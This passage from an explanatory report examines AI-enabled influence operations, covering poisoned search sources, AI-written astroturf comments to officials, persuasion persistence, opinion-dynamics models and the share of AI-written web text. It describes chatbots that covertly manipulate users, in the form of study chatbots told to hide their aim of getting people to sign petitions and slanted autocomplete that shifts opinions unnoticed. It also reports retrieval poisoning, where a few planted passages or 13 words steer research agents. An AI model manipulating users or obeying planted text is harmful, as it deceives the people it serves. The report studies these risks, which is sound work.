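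Li and colleagues also tested how such sources affect a model's answers. They asked four models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, including Crimea, and gave them articles from the state media of the countries involved. Articles from one country moved answers towards that country's claims, most strongly when they came from its English-language outlets, which address foreigners. Mixing articles from all the rival countries made answers more consistent across languages but not more accurate, at least when judged against Wikipedia. The models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were fairly old, so current ones may handle conflicting sources better.

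### How little text it takes

A small amount of planted text can change a chatbot's answer to a narrow question when the chatbot relies on search. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten planted passages made up 0.04% of a collection, and the search tool retrieved planted material 98.2% of the time. Those figures imply a collection of about 25,000 passages, which is closer to an organisation's internal library than to the web. But the web's size doesn't necessarily protect a chatbot, because the chatbot reads only the few pages its search returns. Indicator reports that researchers at Cornell Tech got AI research agents to recommend products that did not exist by adding as few as 13 words to a single page.

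An invented product is an easy case because no other page contradicts it. If someone asks whether NATO caused the war in Ukraine, the search tool can choose from thousands of articles by outlets that disagree. The model has also learned about the subject from a huge number of documents, and its developer has probably trained it to handle political disputes carefully. A few planted pages would have to outweigh all of this, however a user phrased the question.

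Broad opinions are probably harder to change than the Llama experiment suggests. The model had been trained on little Chinese text before, and the 6,400 articles came in a concentrated batch near the end of its training. They would make up about 0.003% of the Chinese collection that Waight and colleagues searched, which has 189 million documents. The researchers expect institutions to have the most influence if they publish a great deal, repeat the same phrases, and use a language that is scarce in training data and spoken mostly in one country. A government can meet those conditions over many years, but LKM, the French advertising agency, probably could not because it spread its articles over many languages.

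### Whether the loop closes

AI-written pages could also keep a false claim circulating without further work from the operator. For example, a chatbot might find an AI-written article and repeat its claim, and a user might put the chatbot's answer in a blog post. Another chatbot could then find both the article and the post, which look like two independent sources. Both may also end up in the training data of later models.

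Researchers have observed several parts of this loop separately. The French and Malaysian operations used AI to produce many articles. Chatbots have cited planted pages, although the best-documented ones, from the Pravda network, are mostly copies and translations of existing propaganda. People have also cited Pravda pages in Wikipedia articles and on X, and many developers train models on Wikipedia. But nobody seems to have traced a planted claim from a chatbot's answer to a new page and back into another answer. This would be hard, because people who publish a chatbot's text often don't say so.

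A planted claim might stop spreading even if chatbots repeat it and users publish what the chatbots told them. Suppose a claim appears on 100 pages, chatbots state it as fact in 10,000 answers, and one user in 1,000 publishes what they were told. That creates ten new pages. If those pages have a proportional effect, they lead to one more, and the claim stops spreading. It would keep spreading only if each page led to more than one new page on average. AI agents that publish what they find without human review could raise that average, but nobody has measured it.

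## How AI-written letters and comments reach officials

An operator who wants to change a policy may only need to convince a few officials that the public already agrees, without changing public opinion itself. A council deciding on a bypass, for example, rarely pays for a poll. Its members read letters, the local paper, petitions, and the comments people send during a public consultation on the proposal.

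### Why effort made letters informative

People who write to officials were never a representative sample, but writing used to take effort. Political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner argue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that this effort showed how much an issue mattered to the writers, especially when many of them made the same points.

Suppose a council thinks there is a 20% chance that most residents oppose the bypass. It knows from experience that it would get 200 letters of objection 80% of the time if they did and 5% of the time if they didn't. When 200 letters arrive, the odds of widespread opposition rise from 1 to 4 to

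(1/4) × (80/5) = 4, or an 80% chance

Now suppose anyone can produce 200 varied letters in an afternoon with a language model, and that half the time somebody will, whatever residents think. The council would then get 200 letters 90% of the time if most residents opposed the bypass and 52.5% of the time if they didn't. The same pile of letters now gives

(1/4) × (90/52.5) ≈ 0.43, or a 30% chance

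A council that hasn't noticed the change will be 80% sure when it should be 30% sure, while one that has noticed will hardly react to the letters. That is unfair to the residents if all 200 of them really spent an evening writing. The council may also miss information that matters no matter how many people wrote, such as a farmer's warning that the proposed route floods every winter.

### An experiment on state legislators

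In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether US state legislators would answer letters written by AI. Students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues. According to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023), the researchers trained GPT-3 on 12 of these, one for each side of each issue, and had it write 100 new letters for each. A program then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, alternating between human and AI letters.

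Legislators answered 17.3% of the human-written letters and 15.4% of the AI-written ones. Response rates were almost identical on gun control and health. The AI-written letters had a slightly higher response rate on education, though the difference could have been due to chance. Their response rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

Kreps and Kriner treated a reply as a sign that the office found the letter credible, since a busy legislator would probably ignore obvious nonsense. But one office replied because it was puzzled by an AI letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents* quotes the reply, which asked whether Rebecca was really the writer's name. GPT-3 also had particular trouble arguing consistently against gun control,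 yet its gun letters got as many replies as the human ones, so some offices may have answered without reading closely. A reply also doesn't show that the legislator changed position, and an office that doesn't reply may still count the letter.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because a current model would be unlikely to make mistakes such as describing Rebecca as a father. Some legislators said they recognised fakes because the letters lacked local detail, or because their districts were so small that an unfamiliar name stood out. An operator with a marketing database could supply both local detail and the names of real residents. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with a newer model.

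Later research has looked at whether AI can get real people to sign petitions. The chatbots in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* had instructions to hide this aim. These signatures would be harder to discount than fake letters, because the signers are real people who would confirm they signed if asked.

### The net neutrality comments

Officials had trouble with mass fake comments well before language models could write well. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for public comments on repealing net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down websites. It received more than 22 million comments, nearly 18 million of them fake, according to an investigation by New York's attorney general (Arbel, 2021).

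About 8.5 million of the fake comments used real people's names and personal details without their consent, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*. They came from a campaign to repeal net neutrality that the broadband industry funded. The industry had hired marketing companies that offered the public prizes, and the campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress, according to CircleID's *18 Million of the 22 Million Net Neutrality Comments Received by FCC* (2021). Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million. New York's attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies directly knew about the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*.

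Net neutrality supporters also submitted fake comments. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* attributes about 7.7 million comments to one college student in California, who used an automated script. Counting the comments would therefore have shown very little about what Americans wanted.

Only 6% of the comments were unique, and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, an average of more than a million copies each. This made the copying obvious, but the attorney general didn't publish her findings until 2021, more than three years after the FCC voted for repeal. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security (2021) warned that AI could soon produce fake comments without such obvious copying.

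### Southern California's clean-air rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 it proposed charging manufacturers a fee on gas furnaces and water heaters and setting targets to raise electric heat pumps to 90% of heater sales by 2036. The agency estimated that the rules would save about 2,500 lives. Most items on its agenda attract fewer than ten comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 emails opposing it. On 6 June the board rejected the rules, seven to five.

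The Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology republished the investigation as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but he did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

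It isn't certain that AI wrote the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages, but its chief executive says the company did not use AI in this campaign. He says it contacted more than half a million people in the region, which would mean about one email for every 25 people.

The evidence about consent is also thin. Agency staff wrote to 172 of the supposed senders and got five answers. Two people confirmed they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the share of senders who knew nothing could be from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, since people whose names were used without their knowledge had more reason to answer than people who had sent an email months earlier and forgotten it. A coalition of California local governments later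 wrote that "many" people had disowned the messages, although the agency knew of three.

Staff also found that several emails in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address, which could happen if a platform sends messages on people's behalf, with their consent. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had drafted.

Some of the opposition was apparently genuine. South Coast AQMD (2025) published individual objections, including one from a retired person on a fixed income who could not afford to refit the house, promised to break the rules and invited the agency to phone. If the board had ignored all written opposition because of the suspicious emails, it would have ignored this person too.

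People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and two changed votes would have reversed the result. However, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, according to Klink. A federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The board might well have rejected the rules without the emails, and nobody has established whether any member voted differently because of them.

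In March 2026, state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate an AI astroturf campaign, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026).

A campaign may need far fewer than 20,000 messages. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a San Francisco Bay Area business group paid a company that uses AI to send at least 85 emails against a similar rule. The air agency's staff then recommended a one-year delay, though again we don't know how much the emails contributed. Ten of the supposed senders told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never written. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the constituents who received their replies didn't know what they were about. The replies exposed the campaign, although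 Kreps and Kriner had counted replies as a success for the AI.

### China-linked accounts in American debates about AI

Foreign operators have also tried to influence policy debates by posing as members of the public, although the best recent example involves social media posts rather than letters. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably run from China, that the company banned.

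The operators of the first group probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They wrote prompts in Chinese asking for short English comments in which supposed Americans complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also asked for comic strips, based on a real regional newspaper's reporting, about the prices a power grid operator pays for generating capacity. Fake accounts on X posted the results alongside links to real news stories.

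The second group produced comments and cartoons that criticised US tariffs and accused the United States of trying to dominate technology. The operators specified that the cartoons should show President Trump and never China's leader, Xi Jinping. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. OpenAI connected the group to other X accounts whose supposed owners falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. ChatGPT had not written those claims.

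OpenAI rated the campaign Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, because it stayed on one platform and most posts got little or no response. OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres and was itself a target. It could have exaggerated the campaign's reach to blame China for opposition to data centres, but it did not.

The campaign could still do some harm if officials overreact to it. The operators chose electricity prices because many Americans were already worried about them, so a councillor who has heard about the Chinese accounts might wrongly suspect a resident who complains about prices.

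### Where help ends and deception begins

Someone who has a language model correct the grammar in a letter to a council, or turn three complaints into a page, is still writing to the council. For some people with disabilities, having a model draft the letter may be the only practical way to take part. A campaign that sends letters in the names of people who have never seen them is committing forgery, even if those people agree with every word.

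A campaign is harder to judge when it uses AI to write a different letter for each supporter to approve with one click. The supporters exist and have agreed to the text, as they would with an ordinary form letter. But officials can see that 20,000 identical letters come from an organised campaign, whereas 20,000 different ones look as if each supporter wrote their own. The campaign therefore misleads officials about how much effort its supporters made, though not about who they are.

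Who wrote a letter matters less when officials weigh arguments rather than count letters. A planning officer can check whether a point about traffic is correct without knowing who wrote it. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and drafts letters and speeches for its customers. A couple in Kent built it after spending hundreds of hours opposing plans to convert a nearby building into a mosque. If every application attracts dozens of long objections, officers will need much more time to check them.

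California's governor signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026. The law makes it illegal to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own letters, as long as they don't send many more than a person ordinarily would. An earlier California law on bots covered only deception meant to sell something or to influence an election, so it did not apply to comments on a clean-air rule.

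LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists no legislator's vote against SB 1159, but two civil liberties groups opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026). Oakland Privacy argued that officials would have no clear criteria for deciding which comments came from people, and would have to invade commenters' privacy to find out. Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias, which makes checking harder. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could avoid answering an awkward request by declaring that an AI had sent it.

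The new offence also applies only when the sender uses AI. If CiviClick used none, as its chief executive says, the offence would not have covered its emails even if every name on them had been forged. It would not have covered the 2017 marketing companies either, unless their software counted as AI under the law's broad definition. A ban on submitting comments in someone else's name without permission, whether or not the sender used AI, would address the harm better.

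### Remedies that agencies have tried or proposed

Southern California's air agency has considered a secure portal for comments. The agency could use it to ask people to confirm each comment before it counts, which should work better than writing to them months later. This would also discourage some genuine commenters, and stricter checks would discourage more.

SB 1159 lets agencies check for AI with the tools that another California law requires large AI companies to provide, but those tools cover only images, audio and video, so an agency would need a separate detector for written comments. In 2023 Kreps and Kriner put the accuracy of the best text detectors at close to 90%. If a detector were 90% accurate on both human and AI text, and 100 of 1,000 comments were AI-written, it would flag 90 of the AI-written comments and 90 of the 900 human-written ones, so half of the flagged comments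 would be human. Even a perfect detector would flag a comment that a disabled resident had legitimately used AI to write, and would pass a forged letter that a person had typed.

Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals from people seeking environmental records. Real people were submitting appeals that included long AI-written passages full of mistakes and irrelevant references. In April 2026 the office stopped accepting appeals by email and now takes them only by post or through a web form, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Staff hoped the form's word limit would make appeals easier to read, though one pointed out that people could still paste AI text into it and another worried about accessibility.

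Each Irish appeal also costs €50, so 20,000 of them would cost €1 million. A fee that high would keep many ordinary people out of a public consultation. With a €1 fee, 20,000 comments would cost only €20,000, which an industry with a lot at stake could easily afford.

Kreps and Kriner recommend that officials rely less on the volume of mail and more on polls and public meetings. A random poll of 600 residents would measure support for a bypass to within about four percentage points, and an operator couldn't change the result by sending more letters. But a poll costs money, and many of the people it reaches may never have thought about the bypass. Officials would still need to read the letters to learn local details, such as which field floods.

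## How small effects build up or fade over time

Experiments on single texts measure opinion within minutes, among people who have all read the text. A campaign's effect on a whole population also depends on how many people it reaches and how long the effect lasts:

average shift = share reached × persuasion effect × share that lasts

Suppose an operator gets an article read by 10% of an electorate, the article moves those readers by three percentage points, and 40% of the effect survives until election day. The average shift is

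0.10 × 3 × 0.40 = 0.12 points

If the three points mean that three more readers in every hundred support a candidate, that is 60,000 readers in an electorate of 50 million. If all of them would otherwise have voted for the other candidate, the margin shifts by 120,000 votes. That could decide a very close election, especially if the 60,000 lived in the districts where the race was tightest. It would not change the result of an election won by a million votes.

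Opposing messages cancel most of this effect. If the other side reaches 8% of the electorate with an equally good article, the net shift is 0.024 points, or 12,000 people. If AI then makes both articles 20% more persuasive, the net gain rises only to 14,400 people. A campaign gains more on subjects where nobody argues the other side.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* points out that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The 10% in the example is a high estimate, since it means five million readers.

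### How quickly an effect fades

The 40% in the example is roughly what experiments have found after a month. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) randomly assigned people recruited online to read either one of five real opinion articles, on subjects such as climate and a flat tax, or nothing. Readers' opinions moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale. According to the World Economic Forum (2018), the gap between readers and non-readers had closed by about half when they were asked again after 10 days, and had hardly changed further after 30.

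If the effect had kept halving every ten days, only an eighth would have remained after 30. So part of the effect seems to fade quickly, while the rest lasts much longer. Conversations with AI show a similar pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that they lost about 60% of their effect in a month. At that rate, almost nothing would be left after ten months. But *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* followed up with its participants five to ten months later and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original (the margin of error runs from 3% to 26%). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

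An operator who wants to change votes therefore has a reason to publish shortly before an election. One who wants to influence policy may have less need to hurry, but the audience is harder to persuade. Coppock and colleagues ran a second experiment with journalists, congressional staff and other policy professionals. The *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* gives the average effect on them as 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 for the general public.

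Two of the three researchers worked at the Cato Institute, a think tank that published 944 opinion articles in 2015 and so had an interest in finding that such articles change people's views. Cato paid the participants but agreed in advance that the study could be published whatever the result. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) got less consistent results with partisan news in *Dynamic Persuasion*. A Fox News article against legalising marijuana still had an effect about two weeks later, but the effect of one against breaking up technology companies had almost vanished after a week.

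### What repetition adds

A campaign can publish again before the first effect has faded. Suppose it publishes one article a month, each article moves readers by three points, and 40% of any effect survives each month. Just after the latest article, the total effect approaches

3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + … = 3 / (1 − 0.4) = 5 points

The effect then falls to two points before the next article appears. On these assumptions, the campaign could continue for years without its effect ever exceeding five points. The limit would be higher if part of each article's effect lasts, as the op-ed experiment suggests, and lower if the second article persuades people less than the first.

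Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign that two articles a week apart moved people more than one, but their estimate was extremely imprecise. Two Fox News articles could have had anywhere from about minus five to almost six times the effect of one. The researchers calculated that even if the second article worked as well as the first, they would need between 12,146 and 36,439 participants to detect its effect, depending on how many versions they compared. So we don't know how much more a long campaign would persuade people than a single article.

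There is much more evidence that repetition makes a factual claim seem true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know. Later they rate the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones, and they tend to rate the repeated ones higher. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

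*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repeating a statement raised ratings of its truth by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. That is about 11 points on a 100-point scale if ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points. For news headlines the effect was only 0.17 standard deviations, or about five points, perhaps because people are more careful with news.

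Repeating a claim in different words seemed to work at least as well as repeating it exactly, although only 16 of the 366 results came from reworded claims. This would suit an operator who uses a language model to vary the wording. The effect also seems to last. It was 0.46 in immediate tests and 0.25 after more than a week, but other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

The effect shrank to 0.10, and may have disappeared, when participants had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it. People scrolling through a news feed rarely do this. General warnings that some statements might be false made no clear difference.

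People can come to believe a claim without changing their opinion. A resident might come to believe that a bypass will cost £40 million and still want it. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* mentions a study that found the effect with statements of opinion, but most experiments have used trivia. They also usually repeat each statement only once, so we can learn little from them about what the fiftieth repetition adds.

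### When people influence each other

Readers also talk to each other, which could multiply a campaign's effect. Researchers have studied this with simple mathematical models. In the DeGroot model, which *Recent advances in opinion propagation dynamics (2020)* describes, people repeatedly replace their opinion with an average of the opinions they encounter. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, people also stay partly attached to their starting view. *Intransigence or compromise (2026)* gives the full version, in which people differ in how stubborn they are and whom they listen to.

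A simpler version treats everyone alike. Let *x*₀ be the share of residents who support a bypass at the start. Let *f* be the share of messages about the bypass that come from an operator's accounts, which always support it. Let *L* be openness, the weight people give to the messages they read. They give the remaining weight, 1 − *L*, to their starting view.

If support among residents is currently *x*, the average level of support in the messages they read is *f* + (1 − *f*)*x*. After the next round of reading, support is

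new *x* = *L*[*f* + (1 − *f*)*x*] + (1 − *L*)*x*₀

Support settles when another round no longer changes it, so that the new *x* equals the old one. Moving every term that contains *x* to the left gives

*x*[1 − *L*(1 − *f*)] = *Lf* + (1 − *L*)*x*₀

and therefore

*x* = [*Lf* + (1 − *L*)*x*₀] / [1 − *L*(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 40% of residents support the bypass at first and 2% of the messages come from the operator. If openness is 0.5, support settles at

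(0.01 + 0.20) / 0.51 ≈ 0.41

If openness is 0.9, it settles at

(0.018 + 0.04) / 0.118 ≈ 0.49

The same campaign gains about one point when openness is 0.5 and nine when it is 0.9. In the first round, the operator's messages gain only 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively. Most of the difference comes later, as residents repeat their slightly changed views to each other, because stubborn residents soon stop passing the change on while open ones continue. If openness were exactly 1, every resident would eventually support the bypass, however few messages the operator sent.

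Opponents can again undo much of this. If another 2% of messages come from accounts that always oppose the bypass, support at an openness of 0.9 settles at about 43% instead of 49%.

The result depends heavily on openness, which researchers rarely measure. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network (2026)*, which compares this kind of model with a simulation built on a language model, sets openness at 0.5 for everyone except the agents that never change. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents (2026)* shows how much this choice matters. In its simulations, the same bias in how AI agents passed on opinions moved agents a long way if they had no attachment to their starting views, but only a little if they did.

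An ordinary persuasion experiment can't show whether small effects build up or fade because it measures only the first round, where a survey would struggle to tell 0.6 points from 1.1. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months and record both their opinions and what they read. They would also have to separate influence from people's habit of choosing friends who already agree with them.

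Persuasion effects fade, and people seem to drift back towards their earlier views, which is some evidence against an openness close to 1. But they may drift back because they forget the argument rather than because they are stubborn. Two percent of the messages in a national debate is also a large number.

### Writing assistants that change their users' views

A steady push in one direction could also come from a writing assistant that leans the same way for millions of users.

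*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with a slanted assistant. The assistant changed its users' views and made them twice as likely as people writing without AI to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, according to *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023).

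Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues have since tested the same idea on political subjects, including the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should vote. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants, according to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. Participants wrote with an assistant that suggested slanted ways to complete their sentences, then answered a survey. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that users moved about half a point towards the AI's view on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 12.5 points out of 100.

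Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-made arguments to read. The researchers attribute this to people writing the slanted view themselves, which can change what they think. But attitudes also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggestions, so just seeing them must have had some effect.

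*AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, from Neuroscience News, reports that participants didn't notice their opinions had changed, and that telling them about the bias before or after the task didn't counter the shift. The survey came right after the writing task, so the shift may fade over time, like other persuasion effects. But someone who uses an assistant every day would keep getting new suggestions before the earlier effect had faded.

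*IssueBench (2025)* tested how models lean when nobody slants them on purpose. It combined 3,916 kinds of writing request, taken from real conversations with chatbots, with 212 political issues. The models tested leaned in very similar ways on most issues. Opposite slants would partly cancel out, as opposing campaigns do. If most models lean the same way, that doesn't happen, and switching to another company's assistant won't help much. Developers may have changed the slants since, and a model's unintended slant is usually milder than one that researchers create deliberately.

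### How much text AI now writes

A shared slant can affect many more readers if AI writes much of what they read. To estimate how much AI writes, researchers use detectors, which are programs that look for patterns typical of AI text. Detectors make mistakes, and they usually can't show whether the AI supplied the opinion or only tidied up the prose.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl. They estimated false alarms from pages collected before 2022, when hardly any text came from AI. Their main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones, so the raw counts would have been badly wrong. They also estimated how much AI text the detectors missed, using text known to be AI-written, and corrected for both errors. They estimate that about 24% of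 pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has recently been growing by about eight percentage points a year.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector from the same company and found a much lower share among English pages. Other studies have looked only at new material. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive soon after the sites appeared. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) checked 186,507 articles from 1,528 newspapers.

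| Researchers | What they sampled | Share written or edited by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages in all languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only web pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | Over a third |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
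| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, summer 2025 | 9% |
| Russell and colleagues | Opinion articles in three leading US newspapers, summer 2025 | 4.5% |

Detector errors explain only a little of the gap between 10% and 33% for English pages. The methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* suggests a false-alarm rate of about 1%. If the detector catches 72% of AI text, as it did in one of the tests that Visokay and colleagues ran, the corrected share is

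(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13, or 13%

Visokay and colleagues also excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the total, while Pew describes no such filter. Even if none of those short pages contained AI text, excluding them would raise 13% only to about 22%. The teams also set their detectors' cut-offs differently, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

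The newspaper figure looks more reliable. An independent test found that the detector wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 150 of these articles, and it flagged about 17,000. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the detector, but a rival detector agreed with it on 88% of 1,000 test articles. Russell and colleagues read 200 of the flagged articles and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI.

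At the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, opinion articles were over six times as likely as news articles to contain AI-generated text. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent guests, including senators and chief executives. These papers' opinion pages are some of the most influential, and a guest who lets a model draft the argument may pass on the model's slant without noticing.

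AI text probably makes up less than 24% of what people read. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as those of dog walkers and roofing contractors, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most connected ones. Most of these pages also have nothing to do with politics, so they are unlikely to affect political opinions.

### Whether AI text narrows the range of opinion

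Suppose that AI writes a fifth of what residents read about the bypass, and that 60% of this text supports it. In the averaging model, with 40% support at first and an openness of 0.5, support settles at

(0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

This three-point gain is larger than the one-point gain of the operator whose accounts supplied 2% of messages and always supported the bypass. A mild slant can therefore shift opinion more than a determined campaign if it appears in enough messages. The slant would also bring villages with different starting views closer together, because the same text would push all of them towards 60%.

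There is some evidence that AI makes writing more alike. *When Stereotypes GTG (2024)* reviews experiments in which people who wrote with an AI assistant produced more similar essays, though how similar depended on the model. In one experiment, Indian writers who used AI described their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms, closer to how a Western outsider might see them.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for the same pattern on the web. AI-written or AI-assisted sites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other sites were, and much more positive in tone. But sites can be similar because they cover the same subjects, even if they don't share opinions. If businesses use AI mainly for marketing, their pages will be similar and positive regardless of their owners' political views.

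Dolezal and colleagues found no reliable sign that writing styles became more uniform or false statements more common as AI text increased. This is fairly weak evidence that nothing changed, because they compared only 33 monthly samples and could have missed a modest trend. In newspapers, Russell and colleagues found invented claims 8.2 times as often in articles flagged as AI-generated as in human-written news.

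All of this evidence concerns text. It is harder to find out whether people's opinions have become more alike, because almost everyone online now reads some AI-written text, which leaves hardly anyone to serve as a control group.

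## What real influence operations have achieved

Influence operations are easier to study than the gradual spread of AI text. Investigators can often identify an operation's posts and articles. Most people never see them, so researchers can compare people who saw them with people who didn't, though few studies have done this.

### What investigators can measure

Output is the easiest part of an influence operation to measure. Researchers can count the articles and posts, and an AI company whose model wrote them can also read the instructions the operators gave it.

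Reach is harder to measure, because usually only the platform can tell real viewers from fake ones. Outsiders see a view count, which operators can inflate. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that, before the 2026 US midterm elections, Russian operators used bots to add views to fake posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates.

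Engagement (likes, comments and shares) can show that a view count is misleading. *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the research company Graphika (Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, 2025), describes Shadow Play, a network of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels with 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Some of its videos had no comments, and the comments on others probably came from fake accounts. But engagement is also an imperfect guide, because many people read a post without reacting, and some who react are making fun of it.

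To find out whether an operation changed opinions, researchers need to survey the same people before and after they saw its posts, and to know which posts they saw. Effects on outcomes such as election results are even harder to measure, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the operation.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, now at OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020 so investigators could compare influence operations without knowing whether the operations had changed anyone's mind. An operation "breaks out" when its material spreads from the community where the operators posted it to real people elsewhere.

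| Category | How far the material has spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | The China-linked comments about American data centres |
| Two | Several platforms without breaking out on any, or several communities on one platform | LKM's 70 invented news sites |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The campaign for the International Burke Institute |
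| Four | Media outside the social platforms | The Bogus Bylines articles |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other prominent person repeats it | Dark Clark's school event in Peru |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | The 2016 protests in Houston would fit |

The scale is useful because outsiders can see most of these steps as they happen. Investigators can also treat a rise from Two to Four as a warning that a story may soon reach far more people.

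But the categories describe the route a story took, not how many people it reached. An operation reaches Category Four when a small weekly paper prints its operator's column, even if only fifty people read it. A video that five million people watch on a single platform could stay in Category Two. A high rating also doesn't mean that anyone believed the story, since a politician may repeat it to an audience that already thought something similar.

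### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

The best evidence on whether influence operations change opinions comes from two studies of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the Houston protests. Both studies cover posts written by human staff before AI could write usable propaganda.

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses repeated surveys of nearly 1,500 American Twitter users during the election campaign. It also uses posts from the accounts these people followed to count how many of the agency's posts could have appeared in each person's feed.

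Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to Twitter posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency during the 2016 US election campaign and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it was among strong Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

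A survey of 1,500 people has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so it could easily miss a small effect that might have been enough to change the result of the election. Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by a total of about 78,000 votes out of nearly 14 million. If 39,000 of his voters, less than 0.3% of everyone who voted in those states, had chosen Hillary Clinton instead, the three states would have been roughly tied.

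The concentration of exposure is therefore better evidence than the null result. About a fifth of American adults used Twitter in 2016. If the same was true of voters in these three states, 2.8 million of them used it, and the most exposed 1% came to

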